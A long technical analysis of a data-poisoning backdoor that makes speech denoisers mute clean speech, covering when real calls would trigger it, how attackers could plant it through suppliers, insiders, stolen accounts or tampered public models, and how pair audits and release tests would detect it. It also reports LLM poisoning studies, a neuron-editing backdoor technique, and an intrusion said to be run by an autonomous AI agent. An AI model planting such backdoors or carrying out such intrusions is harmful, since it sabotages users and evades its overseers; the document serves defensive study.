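Switching from a microphone at 1 metre to a headset gains 22 dB, almost as much as the 25 dB gained by moving from a busy office to a very quiet room.

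Measurements with live speakers agree with the headset column. *SPRAAKLAB*, which describes a mobile laboratory for recording speech, reports SNRs of about 50 dB in two rooms with 34 dBA of noise and about 43 dB with 39 dBA of noise. Adding the noise level to the SNR gives a speech level of 82 to 84 dBA, as expected for a microphone 6 to 8 cm from the mouth. For recordings made at a festival, where the SNR was 34.5 dB in 72 dBA of noise, the same calculation gives an implausible 107 dBA, so the two figures probably don't apply to the same point in space.

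For microphones farther away, research on hearing aids is a better guide, because a listener's ear is about as far from the talker as a laptop or smart speaker. *The Acoustic Environments in Which Older Adults Wear Their Hearing Aids* reviews recordings that 20 hearing-aid users made in daily life. In noise of 55 to 60 dBA, the SNR was 8 to 12 dB, which is higher than the 5 dB in the table, partly because people raise their voices in noise. Above 75 dBA, the SNR is usually near zero or negative.

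*Listening efficiency in adult cochlear-implant users compared with normally-hearing controls* used similar values to represent everyday life, with speech at 65 dBA and noise at 45, 55 and 61 dBA (SNRs of 20, 10 and 4 dB). An SNR of 30 dB is unusual at these distances but not unheard of, since conversation without background noise made up 11.5% of the situations the hearing-aid users recorded. They chose what to record, so the true share could be higher or lower.

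*Acoustic Impact of Working from Home* (Larm, 2021) describes an experiment that exposed people to recorded office noise at 39 and 51 dBA. Speech would have an SNR of about 25 dB in the quieter noise and 13 dB in the louder with a laptop microphone 60 cm away, and about 43 and 31 dB with a headset. A noisy office therefore doesn't reliably protect someone who wears a headset.

On a street, traffic can be as loud as the caller's speech at the phone's microphone. eVADER's *Notes on the background noise in Europe* (2014) lists levels of 74 to 83 dB for places with moderate traffic, recorded on the pavement 1 metre from the road. Speech reaches 80 dBA about 10 cm from the mouth, where the microphone sits when a phone is held to the ear. The SNR is then between −3 and 6 dB, or up to about 16 dB if the caller speaks 10 dB louder. In a car at motorway speed, where the noise is perhaps 70 dBA, the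 SNR is about 10 dB at a normal speaking volume.

These estimates use dBA, which gives low frequencies less weight because the ear is less sensitive to them. A hum at 100 Hz counts for 19 dB less than its physical strength. The SNR formula that Zhou and colleagues use weights all frequencies equally, so a room with rumbling ventilation can have a much lower SNR than the table shows. Many microphones and calling apps remove the lowest frequencies, which narrows the difference.

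### The gap between noisy and clean

Valentini-Botinhao, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating RNN-based speech enhancement methods for noise-robust Text-to-Speech*, created the VoiceBank-DEMAND dataset for work on cleaning up speech used to build synthetic voices. They mixed voice recordings with noise from places such as a kitchen, a restaurant, a metro and a busy junction. The signal-to-noise ratio goes up to 15 dB in the training mixtures and 17.5 dB in the test mixtures. Researchers still use the dataset in this form, including for *HC-AINet*, a denoiser published in October 2026.

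Most of the SNRs in the table above fall between these mixtures and the noise-free speech of the poisoned pairs. A laptop at 1 metre in a quiet home gives 20 dB, and a phone on the desk at 30 cm gives 30 dB. The training data contain no examples at either SNR.

MP-SENet's output is estimated to switch from speech to silence at an SNR between 17.5 dB and roughly 30 dB, but nobody has measured exactly where. The upper limit is less certain because it comes from the quiet room's noise level in dBA, which gives little weight to low frequencies. If the smartphone recordings contained much low-frequency noise, the model output silence at an SNR well below 30 dB, and more users would be at risk.

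If the backdoor triggers above a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, it silences a laptop user 60 cm from the microphone in any room quieter than about 44 dBA. If the threshold is 30 dB, the room has to be quieter than about 34 dBA. Many quiet homes fall between these two levels, so the backdoor could silence a large share of people working from home or only a few, depending on the threshold.

There may also be no single switching point. The internal values of MUSE that Amar and colleagues measured change almost linearly with the SNR, with no sudden step where speech becomes "clean". A backdoor could still turn this gradual change into an abrupt one, but nothing in an ordinary denoiser determines where that would happen. The content of the speech may matter too. Hou and Kodrasi (2025), in *Influence of Clean Speech Characteristics on Speech Enhancement Performance*, found that denoisers perform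 very differently on different utterances from the same speaker. If a backdoored model's detection of clean speech varies similarly, a user near the switching point would lose only some sentences.

#### The training range moves the switch

The size of the gap depends on how noisy the unpoisoned training pairs are, and developers choose very different SNR ranges for them. The attacker would replace the cleanest 10% of these pairs. The last column below shows the SNR at which that 10% would begin, assuming SNRs are spread evenly over the range.

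| Training data | SNR of the noisy inputs | Cleanest 10% begin at |
|---|---|---|
| VoiceBank-DEMAND | 0 to 15 dB | 15 dB |
| Amazon's smart-speaker model | −5 to 15 dB | 13 dB |
| Microsoft's public collection, common research setting | −5 to 15 dB | 13 dB |
| Extended VoiceBank-DEMAND | −10 to 20 dB | 20 dB |
| Microsoft's public collection, original setting | 0 to 40 dB | 36 dB |

Chhetri, Hilmes and colleagues report the Amazon figures in *On the Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Speech Enhancement*. They expect a smart speaker to operate at SNRs of −5 to 20 dB in homes, so the cleanest speech they plan for is only 5 dB above the top of the training range. *MambAttention* (2025) is the source for the extended VoiceBank-DEMAND set and the narrower setting of Microsoft's collection.

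The last row is the important exception. *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (2020), which introduced Microsoft's collection, draws the SNR at random between 0 and 40 dB. If an attacker replaced the cleanest 10% of pairs, about one in six of the remaining honest pairs would still have an SNR between 30 and 36 dB and would teach the model to let such speech through. The switch would therefore have to lie above 36 dB, where it would affect someone with a headset in a quiet home but not most laptop users.

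The backdoor might also work less well with such data. At 36 dB, the noise has only about 1/4,000 of the power of the speech. The model would have to distinguish this from no noise at all, but the internal values of MUSE and MP-SENet hardly change above 30 dB. This is an inference, since Zhou and colleagues didn't use training data of this kind. We also can't tell from the published ranges what the makers of commercial products use.

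### Echo, microphone noise and automatic volume

Every room adds echo to the voice, and how that echo affects the trigger depends on whether the denoiser is designed to remove it, which many research models are not. Schwarzer and colleagues note that MP-SENet and two other denoisers they attacked are designed to output speech with its echo intact. Amar and colleagues found that MP-SENet raised the PESQ score of echoing speech only from 1.66 to 1.69. After further training on echoing speech, the same model reached 3.36.

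A denoiser that ignores echo would not treat it as noise, so echo alone would do little to stop speech from triggering the backdoor, unless the backdoor had come to rely on the lack of echo in the studio recordings in its training data. Homes are a fair test of this because, as Larm points out, they usually lack the sound-absorbing ceilings of modern offices.

The picture changes for a product that removes echo as well as noise, as Amazon's smart-speaker model does. Its training targets are speech with much less echo, so the poisoned inputs would be dry as well as quiet, and real speech in a room is never completely dry. A standard approximation gives the distance at which the echo is as strong as the direct sound from a source that radiates equally in all directions:

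d = 0.057 · √(V / T)

V is the room's volume in cubic metres, and T is the reverberation time, the seconds a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. In a 50 m³ living room with a reverberation time of 0.4 seconds, d is about 64 cm. At a headset microphone 8 cm from the mouth, the direct voice is about 18 dB stronger than the echo. It is 4 dB weaker than the echo at 1 metre and 13 dB weaker at 3 metres.

If the model treats echo like noise, speech from across the room would look far from clean even with no background noise. Amar and colleagues found some support for this in MUSE. After they trained it on echoing speech, the layers that responded most to echo were largely the same ones that responded most to noise. The calculation exaggerates the problem somewhat because it counts the earliest reflections as echo, even though they help listeners understand speech.

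Microphone noise also lowers the signal-to-noise ratio of clean speech, but the effect is significant only in the quietest rooms. The microphones in phones and laptops typically produce a hiss equivalent to about 30 dBA of room noise. In a 30 dBA room, the combined noise is 33 dBA, and the signal-to-noise ratio of speech from 1 metre drops from 30 to 27 dB. In a 40 dBA room, the loss is less than half a decibel. With a headset, the voice is so loud at the microphone that the hiss hardly matters.

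Automatic gain control turns quiet speakers up and loud ones down. At any given moment it changes the voice and the noise equally, so the SNR stays the same, but the gain can change between words and pauses. If the device turns the volume up by 10 dB during a pause, the noise in the pause becomes 10 dB louder relative to the words before it. A recording with an SNR of 30 dB would then have pauses like those of a recording at 20 dB, which might prevent the backdoor from firing. A noise gate, which mutes the microphone between words, instead makes the pauses of a noisy recording silent.

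No experiment has tested whether the models respond to the pauses or to the noise beneath the words, but changes in either could make the fault intermittent. ETSI's *TS 103 224* (2025), a European standard for testing phones in reproduced background noise, warns that a modern phone's processing varies over time, so repeated tests can give slightly different results. Such a difference may be enough to start or stop the fault for a user near the switching point.

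### Speech that another filter has already cleaned

Of the processing steps before the denoiser, noise suppression is the most likely to make noisy speech look clean. If a first denoiser lowers the noise by 15 dB and leaves the voice unchanged, speech with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB reaches the second denoiser at 30 dB. A backdoor in the second denoiser could then affect people in ordinary offices.

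However, filtered speech differs from speech recorded in a quiet room. Zhou and colleagues passed clean recordings through a Wiener filter, a traditional method that turns down the frequencies where it estimates a lot of noise, before giving them to the backdoored CMGAN. The success rate fell from 99.39% to 44.42%, or from 819 to 366 of the 824 recordings. The recordings had no added noise to remove, so the filter evidently changed the voice itself, enough that more than half of them no longer triggered the backdoor.

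This result probably understates the risk from a modern first filter. A neural denoiser should leave fewer traces than a Wiener filter because it is trained to produce output that resembles clean recordings, which are the trigger. The experiment also started with clean speech, whereas the more worrying case starts with noisy speech. Running noisy recordings through an untampered denoiser and then through a backdoored one would answer the question, but nobody seems to have done it.

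### Telephone lines, codecs and lost packets

A denoiser on the speaker's device receives the voice before the network can alter it, although a Bluetooth headset will already have compressed it to send it to the phone or computer. A denoiser on a server or on the listener's device receives the voice after it has crossed the network.

The telephone band (300 to 3,400 Hz) removes much of the rumble of cars and ventilation, so noisy speech may reach the denoiser slightly cleaner. It also removes the upper frequencies of the voice, which might keep clean speech from triggering a backdoor in a model trained on full recordings. The closest experiment suggests that this wouldn't protect the user much. After Zhou and colleagues applied a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, clean speech still silenced CMGAN in 823 of 824 cases. The telephone band was far more effective against the speaker-triggered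 backdoor from Imperial College London.

The model also continued to process noisy speech after the low-pass filter. Its PESQ score fell to 2.30 but stayed above the 1.97 of the unprocessed recordings, so the model can't have silenced many of them. This result is encouraging for an attacker, but the test doesn't reproduce a telephone call. Zhou and colleagues don't state the filter's cutoff frequency, and a low-pass filter keeps the frequencies below 300 Hz, which a traditional telephone line removes.

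Codecs are harder to judge, since Zhou and colleagues tested none. The effects in this table are inferences from how the codecs work.

| Codec | Typical use | Highest frequency | Likely effect on clean speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| G.711 | Landlines and calls into meetings | 3,400 Hz | Adds faint noise while the person is talking |
| AMR-WB | Mobile calls with "HD voice" | 7,000 Hz | Changes the details of the voice but adds little hiss |
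| EVS | Newer mobile calls | 20,000 Hz | As AMR-WB, with smaller changes at high data rates |
| Opus | Calls in browsers and apps | 20,000 Hz | From clear changes at low data rates to almost none at high ones |

G.711 rounds each value of the signal to one of 256 levels. The levels are closer together for quiet sounds than for loud ones, so the rounding error rises and falls with the voice and stays roughly 35 dB below it. By the SNR formula, perfectly clean speech would have an SNR of about 35 dB after this rounding. The pauses remain almost silent. If the backdoor's SNR threshold is below 30 dB, as the quiet-room test suggests, G.711 alone wouldn't stop clean speech from triggering it.

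The SNR formula is much less useful for AMR-WB, EVS and Opus at low data rates. These codecs describe the voice with a mathematical model and rebuild it at the other end. The rebuilt waveform can differ considerably from the original even when a listener hears no noise, and the formula would count the whole difference as noise. A denoiser might treat such speech as clean, because it contains no hiss or traffic, or as unlike anything in its training data. The result probably varies with the denoiser and the data rate.

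These codecs can also stop transmitting during pauses to save data. The receiver then fills each pause with artificial "comfort noise", usually at about the level of the caller's real background, so the speech should seem about as clean as it did before. A system that left the pauses silent would make noisy speech seem cleaner.

Lost packets remove short pieces of speech, often 20 milliseconds each. The receiving software covers a short gap by continuing the preceding sound and usually fades to silence if the gap lasts longer. Neither repair adds steady background noise, so packet loss is unlikely to stop clean speech from triggering the backdoor. It might do so if the model needs a stretch of uninterrupted speech to recognise the trigger, but no one has tested this. Users could also mistake a voice dropout caused by the backdoor for packet loss.

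### A headset meeting, a mobile call and a smart speaker

**A meeting with a headset** comes closest to the laboratory conditions. In a quiet home, the speech has an SNR of about 42 dB, well above the likely switching point of a model trained on noisy data. The microphone is close enough to pick up little echo, and in Teams or Zoom the denoiser normally runs before the codec. A backdoor like the one Zhou and colleagues built would probably silence many of these users on every call. The main protection would be unpoisoned training pairs with an SNR of 40 dB or more. A laptop microphone in the same room gives 20 to 30 dB, and whether that would trigger the backdoor is unknown.

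How clean the speech is on **a mobile call** depends on where the caller is. At home, a phone held to the ear gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 40 dB, and speech would probably trigger a backdoor in the phone's denoiser, as it did in the smartphone recordings from a quiet room. On a busy street or in a fast car, the speech is too noisy. If the denoiser is at the other end of the line, the phone's noise suppression may have made the speech cleaner and the codec may have altered it. The backdoor could plausibly still work there, but the only evidence is that one filter hardly affected it and another stopped it more than half the time.

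**A smart speaker across the room** is a poor target. At 3 metres, the direct voice is about 50 dBA, so the SNR is 10 dB in a room at 40 dBA and 20 dB in a very quiet one, before accounting for microphone noise. Echo adds to the voice level at the microphone, but a denoiser that removes echo may treat it as a further sign of poor quality. These estimates are consistent with the range of −5 to 20 dB that Chhetri and colleagues plan for. The backdoor would mostly stay inactive unless someone in a quiet room spoke into the device from close up.

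## How could the backdoor get into a product?

A headset user in a quiet home is at risk only if somebody has already tampered with the denoiser. Zhou and colleagues consider it realistic for contaminated training pairs to come from an outside supplier, but they don't name any denoiser maker that trains on outside pairs or any case in which someone altered such pairs. A real attacker would have to alter finished training pairs, get into the developer's training pipeline, or tamper with a pretrained model that the developer then uses.

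### Ready-made pairs

The published attack suits a data set whose noisy and clean recordings are already paired, such as VoiceBank-DEMAND. The attacker has to overwrite both recordings in a pair. An attacker with access only to the noisy files can't change the target, which remains speech. If the attacker could edit only the clean files, replacing them with silence would teach the model to mute speech it should process normally, and the developer would soon notice.

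Tampering with the training data in a well-known public archive is difficult to hide, because many laboratories already have copies and anyone can compare a new download with an old one. A company that buys pairs of noisy and clean recordings made to order has no second copy to compare. The supplier also has to provide both recordings when two microphones record the same person at once, one close to the mouth and one across a noisy room, because the developer can't recreate the noisy recording by adding noise to the clean one.

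An incident in July 2026 shows that attackers target the places where developers get their data. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and data sets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder used a malicious data set to run code on one of its data-processing machines, then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. An autonomous AI agent carried out the whole operation, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that one of its unreleased research models was involved.

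However, the intruder used the data set in this case to break in, and the attack didn't require anyone to train a model on it. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had changed any public models or data sets. The incident makes it more plausible that someone could reach stored training data, but it isn't an example of poisoning.

### How many pairs would the attacker need?

Commercial training sets are probably much larger than VoiceBank-DEMAND. The table compares poisoning rates of 2% and 10% for that data set and the amounts of speech that three other research groups used, assuming each hour yields 360 ten-second pairs.

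| Training data | Pairs | 2% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBank-DEMAND | 11,572 | 231 | 1,157 |
| 500 hours (Schröter and colleagues) | 180,000 | 3,600 | 18,000 |
| 1,000 hours (Shetu and colleagues) | 360,000 | 7,200 | 36,000 |
| 4,760 hours (Rika and colleagues) | 1.7 million | 34,000 | 171,000 |

The 500 hours come from Schröter, Maier and colleagues (2022), who built *DeepFilterNet2*, a denoiser for small devices.

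Replacing more pairs takes almost no extra work, since a short program can replace 171,000 as easily as 231. Getting access to enough pairs is harder. Poisoning 10% of a 1,000-hour collection means giving 100 hours of speech silent targets, and a contractor who supplies only 1% of the pairs couldn't reach even the 2% rate.

The attack would be much easier if its success depended on the number of poisoned pairs rather than their share of the data. In that case, 231 pairs might be enough for the 1,000-hour collection, although they would make up only 0.06% of it. Research on language models gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

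Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times more ordinary text than the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text.

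The required number varies between backdoors. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs that used a smaller set of examples to train a language model to make hidden calls to other software. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near that boundary, chance differences between training runs determined the outcome.

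*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that producing gibberish is a simple goal, so the 250-document result doesn't prove that an attacker could plant a more complex behaviour with as few documents. This is little reassurance for denoisers, because producing silence is an equally simple goal.

The trigger is a better reason to doubt that the result carries over. Souly and colleagues used a phrase that practically never appears in ordinary text, so adding unpoisoned documents doesn't contradict the attacker's rule. But clean speech can occur in unpoisoned training pairs, and each such pair trains the denoiser to let it through.

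Suppose that, among the inputs that the network can't distinguish from clean speech, P pairs have silence as the target and H honest pairs have speech. By the earlier calculation for a squared-error loss, speech at −26 dBFS becomes silent only if at least 99% of these pairs have silence as the target, which requires

P ≥ 99 · H

If one in 1,000 honest pairs sounds clean, the attacker has to poison about 9% of the collection, whatever its size. For 1,000 hours, that is roughly 32,000 pairs. Zhou and colleagues avoid much of this problem by replacing the honest pairs that have the highest SNR, but a larger collection has more of these to replace. Real networks follow the formula only approximately, but it suggests that the same number of poisoned pairs could be enough for a collection of any size only if the honest data contain almost no clean speech.

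Denoisers are also smaller than language models, so they might need more poisoned examples. DeepFilterNet2 has 2.31 million parameters, about 1/260 as many as the smallest model that Souly and colleagues trained, and they note that larger models can learn from fewer examples. But a denoiser might need fewer because it is trained on each example more often. Schröter and colleagues passed through their training data 100 times, whereas a language model is typically trained on most documents only once or a few times. In 100 passes, 231 poisoned pairs would appear 23,100 times in total.

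An experiment like the one in *SilentCall*, which varied the number and the share separately, could settle the question for denoisers.

### Developers who mix their own pairs

Many developers mix their own pairs instead of receiving them finished. Microsoft's Deep Noise Suppression Challenge, a series of competitions whose data many researchers use, provides speech and noise as separate recordings, which a program then mixes. Schröter and colleagues used the English part of the fourth challenge's data for DeepFilterNet2, with more than 500 hours of speech and about 150 hours of noise. Two of the four authors worked for WS Audiology, which makes hearing aids, so the practice is at least familiar to a manufacturer.

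Their program mixes the pairs during training and randomly changes properties such as volume and pitch, so an attacker has no stored noisy files to overwrite.

Mixing also ties the input to the target. If s is the speech recording and n the noise, the input is s + n and the target is s. Any change to the speech recording therefore appears on both sides:

| What the attacker changes | Input | Target | What the model learns |
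|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | s + n | s | To remove noise |
| Replaces the speech with silence | n | Silence | To mute noise when nobody is speaking |
| Adds a sound, a, to the speech | s + a + n | s + a | To keep that sound |
| Changes the finished pair | s | Silence | To mute clean speech |

To pair clean speech with silence, an attacker needs control over more than one collection of recordings or over the program that combines them. Replacing speech with silence before mixing does little harm, because a denoiser should be silent when there is only noise. Changing only the noise recordings doesn't produce the backdoor, because the target is still speech.

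This is a serious obstacle to the attack as Zhou and colleagues describe it. A supplier who provides only clean recordings can't plant the clean-speech backdoor, but can spoil a model in other ways, for example by leaving a hum in the speech so that the model learns to preserve it.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a particular product has this protection. VentureBeat reported that Google used supervised learning for Meet, but that term covers training on both purchased pairs and home-made mixtures. Large companies have good reasons to mix their own pairs. They can choose the SNR, add new kinds of noise without recording more speech, and get a practically unlimited number of different pairs from a few hundred hours of audio. Most of them probably do so for at least part of their training data, but one batch of finished pairs from another source would be enough to make the attack possible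 again.

### A contractor, an employee or a stolen account

Someone with inside access to the training pipeline can get around the obstacle. The program that Schröter and colleagues use deliberately adds echo and clipping (the distortion from an overloaded microphone) to the input but leaves the target with less echo and no clipping, so that the model learns to repair both. An employee who can change such a program could also make it produce mismatched pairs. A developer who inspected only the original speech and noise recordings would find nothing wrong.

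Whether someone could plant the backdoor depends more on their job than on whether they are an employee or a contractor. A contractor who records volunteers reading sentences controls only the speech, which isn't enough, but one who delivers finished pairs, prepares the training set or maintains the mixing program could do it. If a company requires a second person to approve every change to the training code, even an insider would have to get the change past a colleague or bypass the check.

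There is little direct evidence for this route. Writing about language models, Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, which an attacker could infiltrate. They add that the practical feasibility of this is less well studied than that of manipulating text on the public web. An attacker can add text to the web by editing or publishing a page, whereas a set of matched audio pairs usually comes from a known research group or supplier.

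An outsider can also gain an insider's access by stealing an account, which has happened repeatedly in software development. StepSecurity, a security company, describes an attacker who used a stolen publishing token, a kind of password, to upload malicious code to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. The upload bypassed the project's automated release process. On 5 June 2026, someone used the same contributor's account to insert malicious files directly into a Microsoft code repository. The files ran code as soon as a developer opened the project in certain programming tools. Hours later, GitHub, the site that hosts the code, disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds.

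On 17 November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of another Microsoft package, agent-framework, which developers use to build AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), the package was downloaded 192,534 times a month. It still worked normally while hidden code copied passwords and access keys, including those for Hugging Face. PyPI blocked the first version, but the attackers still had publishing access and uploaded the second.

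The package isn't audio software, and the attackers wanted credentials. But a stolen Hugging Face key with write permission would let them replace its owner's data sets or models, and access to a company's cloud storage might expose its training data. These incidents are therefore good evidence that attackers can get the access a clean-speech backdoor requires, but not that anyone has used such access to plant one.

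An attacker who can change a company's software might steal data, demand a ransom or disable the product rather than plant a backdoor, since all of these offer more control than muting people in quiet rooms. A clean-speech backdoor makes more sense for someone who can reach the training data but not the finished application, or who wants the damage to look like a fault in the denoiser.

### A tampered model from a public repository

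Developers who mix their own training pairs are still exposed if they start from a model that someone else has tampered with. The attacker can make the mismatched pairs privately and choose any poisoning rate. Yun and colleagues describe this route for the acoustic foundation models they attacked with a siren. The attacker downloads a genuine model, adds a backdoor, publishes the altered version and waits for a developer to adopt it. The attacker doesn't need the original training data or any knowledge of what the developer will use the model for.

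Public denoisers offer attackers a similar opportunity. Schröter and colleagues published DeepFilterNet2 with its code and a pretrained model, so a small company could build it into a product without training anything. It can run in real time on a Raspberry Pi 4, an inexpensive single-board computer. An attacker would have to replace the official files or persuade the company to download an altered copy. Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with DeepFilterNet2.

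Nobody seems to have tested whether further training can add a clean-speech backdoor to a finished denoiser. The model may already have learned to leave clean speech unchanged, and the attacker would have to undo this without damaging its response to noise. The attacker controls all the new training data, so there is little reason to think this would be impossible.

Using the tampered model to prepare other data would more likely expose the backdoor than spread it. Rika and colleagues, for example, ran their training speech through an existing denoiser to remove leftover noise. If that denoiser had muted clean speech, many of the processed recordings would have been silent.

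Malicious models have appeared in public repositories, though the known danger has mostly been malicious code rather than learned behaviour. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites the nullifAI incident on Hugging Face, in which attackers exploited a file format that can run code when someone loads a model. A newer format, SafeTensors, prevents this, but it can't keep out a backdoor that consists of ordinary parameter values. Hugging Face offers digital signatures that can show who published a model file, but few developers use them.

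A company that trains its own denoiser also has to protect the finished file, because an attacker might be able to add a backdoor after training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that a technique called Lazarus can add a backdoor to a language model that operates other software by changing fewer than ten neurons, without retraining. The attacker has to modify the stored parameters, and a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could make this possible, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

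Lazarus uses neurons that are normally almost inactive to detect a trigger and output a command. It is unknown whether a small denoiser has enough spare neurons for a similar change. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam agrees that the threat is worth preparing for but says the "framing gets ahead of the evidence".

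The other account, *Trained to betray* by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), is about AI agents that write software. It discusses how poisoned data sets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can cause an attacker's code to run on another machine. Both accounts support treating outside data and models as possible means of attack, but neither is about a denoiser.

### Has anyone found an audio backdoor in a product?

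None of the incidents described here involved an audio backdoor in a deployed product. The intrusions at Hugging Face and Microsoft used malicious code, and Lazarus is a research demonstration. Researchers themselves created the audio backdoors that respond to rain, sirens, echoes, a particular voice or clean speech.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that products are free of such backdoors, because a backdoor that rarely fired could go unrecognised. Even if the maker traced a resulting fault to the denoiser, it might replace the model without finding out whether a mistake in the training data or deliberate tampering had caused it.

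## Would testing or built-in safeguards stop it?

Playing a few clean recordings through the finished denoiser would almost certainly expose a backdoor that outputs silence. A developer can also find the poisoned pairs before training, and software around the denoiser can keep a voice audible even if the backdoor reaches the product. Zhou and colleagues tested only filters and fine-tuning, and neither removed the backdoor.

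### Checking the training pairs

In an honest pair, the target is quieter than the input because the noise is missing. If the noise is unrelated to the speech, the difference in level depends only on the SNR:

level lost = 10 · log₁₀( 1 + 10^(−SNR/10) )

In an unpoisoned training pair, the clean target has less energy than the noisy input, by about 3 dB at an SNR of 0 dB and about 6 dB at −5 dB. In a poisoned pair, the target is all zeros, so it has no energy. An audit program could therefore flag every pair whose energy drops by more than, say, 30 dB from input to target. In VoiceBank-DEMAND, where no training pair has an SNR below 0 dB, it should flag all 1,157 poisoned pairs and no others.

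The wide margin matters for denoisers that also remove echo. Suppose the target contains only the direct voice of someone speaking 3 metres from the microphone in an ordinary living room. By the earlier estimate, the echo is 13 dB stronger than the direct voice, so even without noise, the target in an untampered pair would be about 13 dB quieter than the input.

A silent target alone doesn't prove tampering, because some developers deliberately include noise-only inputs to teach the model to output silence when nobody is speaking. In GitHub's *Denoised audio 0db on NSDTSEA*, a user of a public denoiser points to a setting that does this for 10% of the training inputs, the same share that Zhou and colleagues usually poisoned. The user suspected, but hadn't tested, that this setting made the output tend towards silence as training went on. The audit therefore also has to check whether the input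 contains speech, which a voice activity detector can do easily because the poisoned inputs are clean speech.

A developer could find the poisoned pairs with the same SNR formula the attacker uses to select them. Once a pair's target is silent, the speech power in the formula is zero and the SNR is minus infinity. Sorting the finished collection by SNR would therefore put all the poisoned pairs at the bottom of the list.

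Replacing speech with a fixed phrase calls for a different check, because the phrase can be as loud as the speech it replaces. If the two are equally loud, the SNR formula gives about −3 dB, which is normal for many training sets. What gives the pair away is that the target isn't contained in the input. Correlation measures this:

c = Σ x·y / √( Σ x² · Σ y² )

It is 1 if the two recordings have the same waveform and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

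| Pair | Level lost | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, SNR 15 dB | 0.1 dB | 0.98 |
| Honest, SNR 0 dB | 3.0 dB | 0.71 |
| Honest, SNR −5 dB | 6.2 dB | 0.49 |
| Honest, SNR −10 dB | 10.4 dB | 0.30 |
| Clean speech paired with silence | Everything | Undefined |
| Clean speech paired with an equally loud phrase | 0 dB | About 0 |

Correlation works less well if the target has much less echo than the input or starts slightly later. In those cases, a developer can run both recordings through a speech recogniser and compare the words. Counting repeated target sentences would also help, because no single sentence should be the target in 10% of the pairs.

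These checks need only one pass through the data, while training may need a hundred. But they have to examine the pairs that the training program receives, not just the original recordings, in case someone has tampered with the mixing program. A company that adopts a finished model from elsewhere may have no training data to check.

It is unclear how many developers run such checks. *Towards Robust Speech Models* (2025), which proposes a defence for speech recognisers, assumes that developers have too much data to verify thoroughly, notice only obvious anomalies, and reject a model that does badly on validation data. A thousand silent targets are an obvious anomaly only if the developer measures the targets.

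### Tests before release

A release test needs very few clean recordings to expose the backdoor. In laboratory tests, models trained with the highest-SNR pairs poisoned silenced at least 99% of clean recordings. Even the weakest backdoor, a CMGAN with randomly chosen poisoned pairs, silenced 76%. If the recordings are independent, the chance that four all pass through that model normally is 0.24⁴, or about 0.3%.

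The test recordings should include some with no added noise. If a denoiser's unpoisoned training data had signal-to-noise ratios up to 36 dB, the backdoor might mute only speech cleaner than that, and a test with speech at 30 dB would miss it.

Common benchmarks don't test how models handle clean speech as input. The test recordings in VoiceBank-DEMAND have signal-to-noise ratios of at most 17.5 dB, and the tampered models handled them well. The backdoored FlowSE had a slightly higher PESQ score than the untampered one, so a developer who chose between the two by this score would have picked the tampered model. Computing PESQ requires the clean recordings, so running all 824 through the denoiser as well would take little extra work.

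*DeepFilterNet* (Schröter, Escalante-B. and colleagues, 2023) reports scores on this benchmark for three versions of its public denoiser. *DeepFilterNet3-MLX* (aufklarer), a conversion of the third version for Apple computers, reports a similar test in which the converted model and the original both had a PESQ score of 2.900 on 30 noisy clips. This is good evidence that the conversion worked, but the test did not cover clean inputs. If the original had a clean-speech backdoor, an accurate conversion would preserve it.

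#### Listening tests

In ITU-T P.835, the standard listening test for noise suppression, listeners rate the speech, the background noise and the overall quality separately. According to *Effect of Language Proficiency on Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms* (Naderi, Mittag and colleagues, 2020), every P.835 experiment should include twelve reference conditions, which show listeners the full range from good to bad. One is clean speech, four add car noise at SNRs of 0, 12, 24 and 36 dB, four distort the speech without adding noise, and three combine noise and distortion.

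The test therefore includes clean speech, but as an example of good quality. The testers prepare the reference recordings with separate tools, and the procedure doesn't require them to run the clean speech through the denoiser they are testing, though doing so would be simple. Naderi and colleagues took their clean speech from another ITU recommendation, P.501, which provides recordings of two men and two women in each of several languages.

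An ITU study group consented to a revised text of the standard *P.835* on 17 June 2026. The summary of *P.835* (2026) describes a test method for speech in noise that covers both finished devices and offline simulations. A test of a finished device could easily include a quiet room, but the choice of recordings would still determine whether the backdoor fires.

Average scores can also hide the backdoor. Suppose a denoiser normally scores 4 on a five-point scale, 2% of the test recordings are clean enough to trigger the backdoor, and listeners give each silent output a 1. The average then drops by only 0.06 points. Testers might miss such a small drop, but they would find the fault immediately if they looked at the lowest-scoring recordings.

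#### Telephone acceptance tests

The test for mobile phones is more suitable. 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, specifies how to measure the sound a phone transmits. *Test conditions* limits noise in the test room to −70 dBPa(A), or about 24 dBA, which is quieter than the room where Zhou and colleagues made their smartphone recordings.

An artificial mouth then plays recorded British English speech from P.501 into the phone. *Super-wideband telephony transmission performance test methods* sets the level at −4.7 dBPa, or about 89 dB, at a reference point close to the lips. The speech is about 77 dB at a microphone 10 cm away. Noise from the room and a typical microphone totals about 31 dBA, so the SNR is roughly 46 dB.

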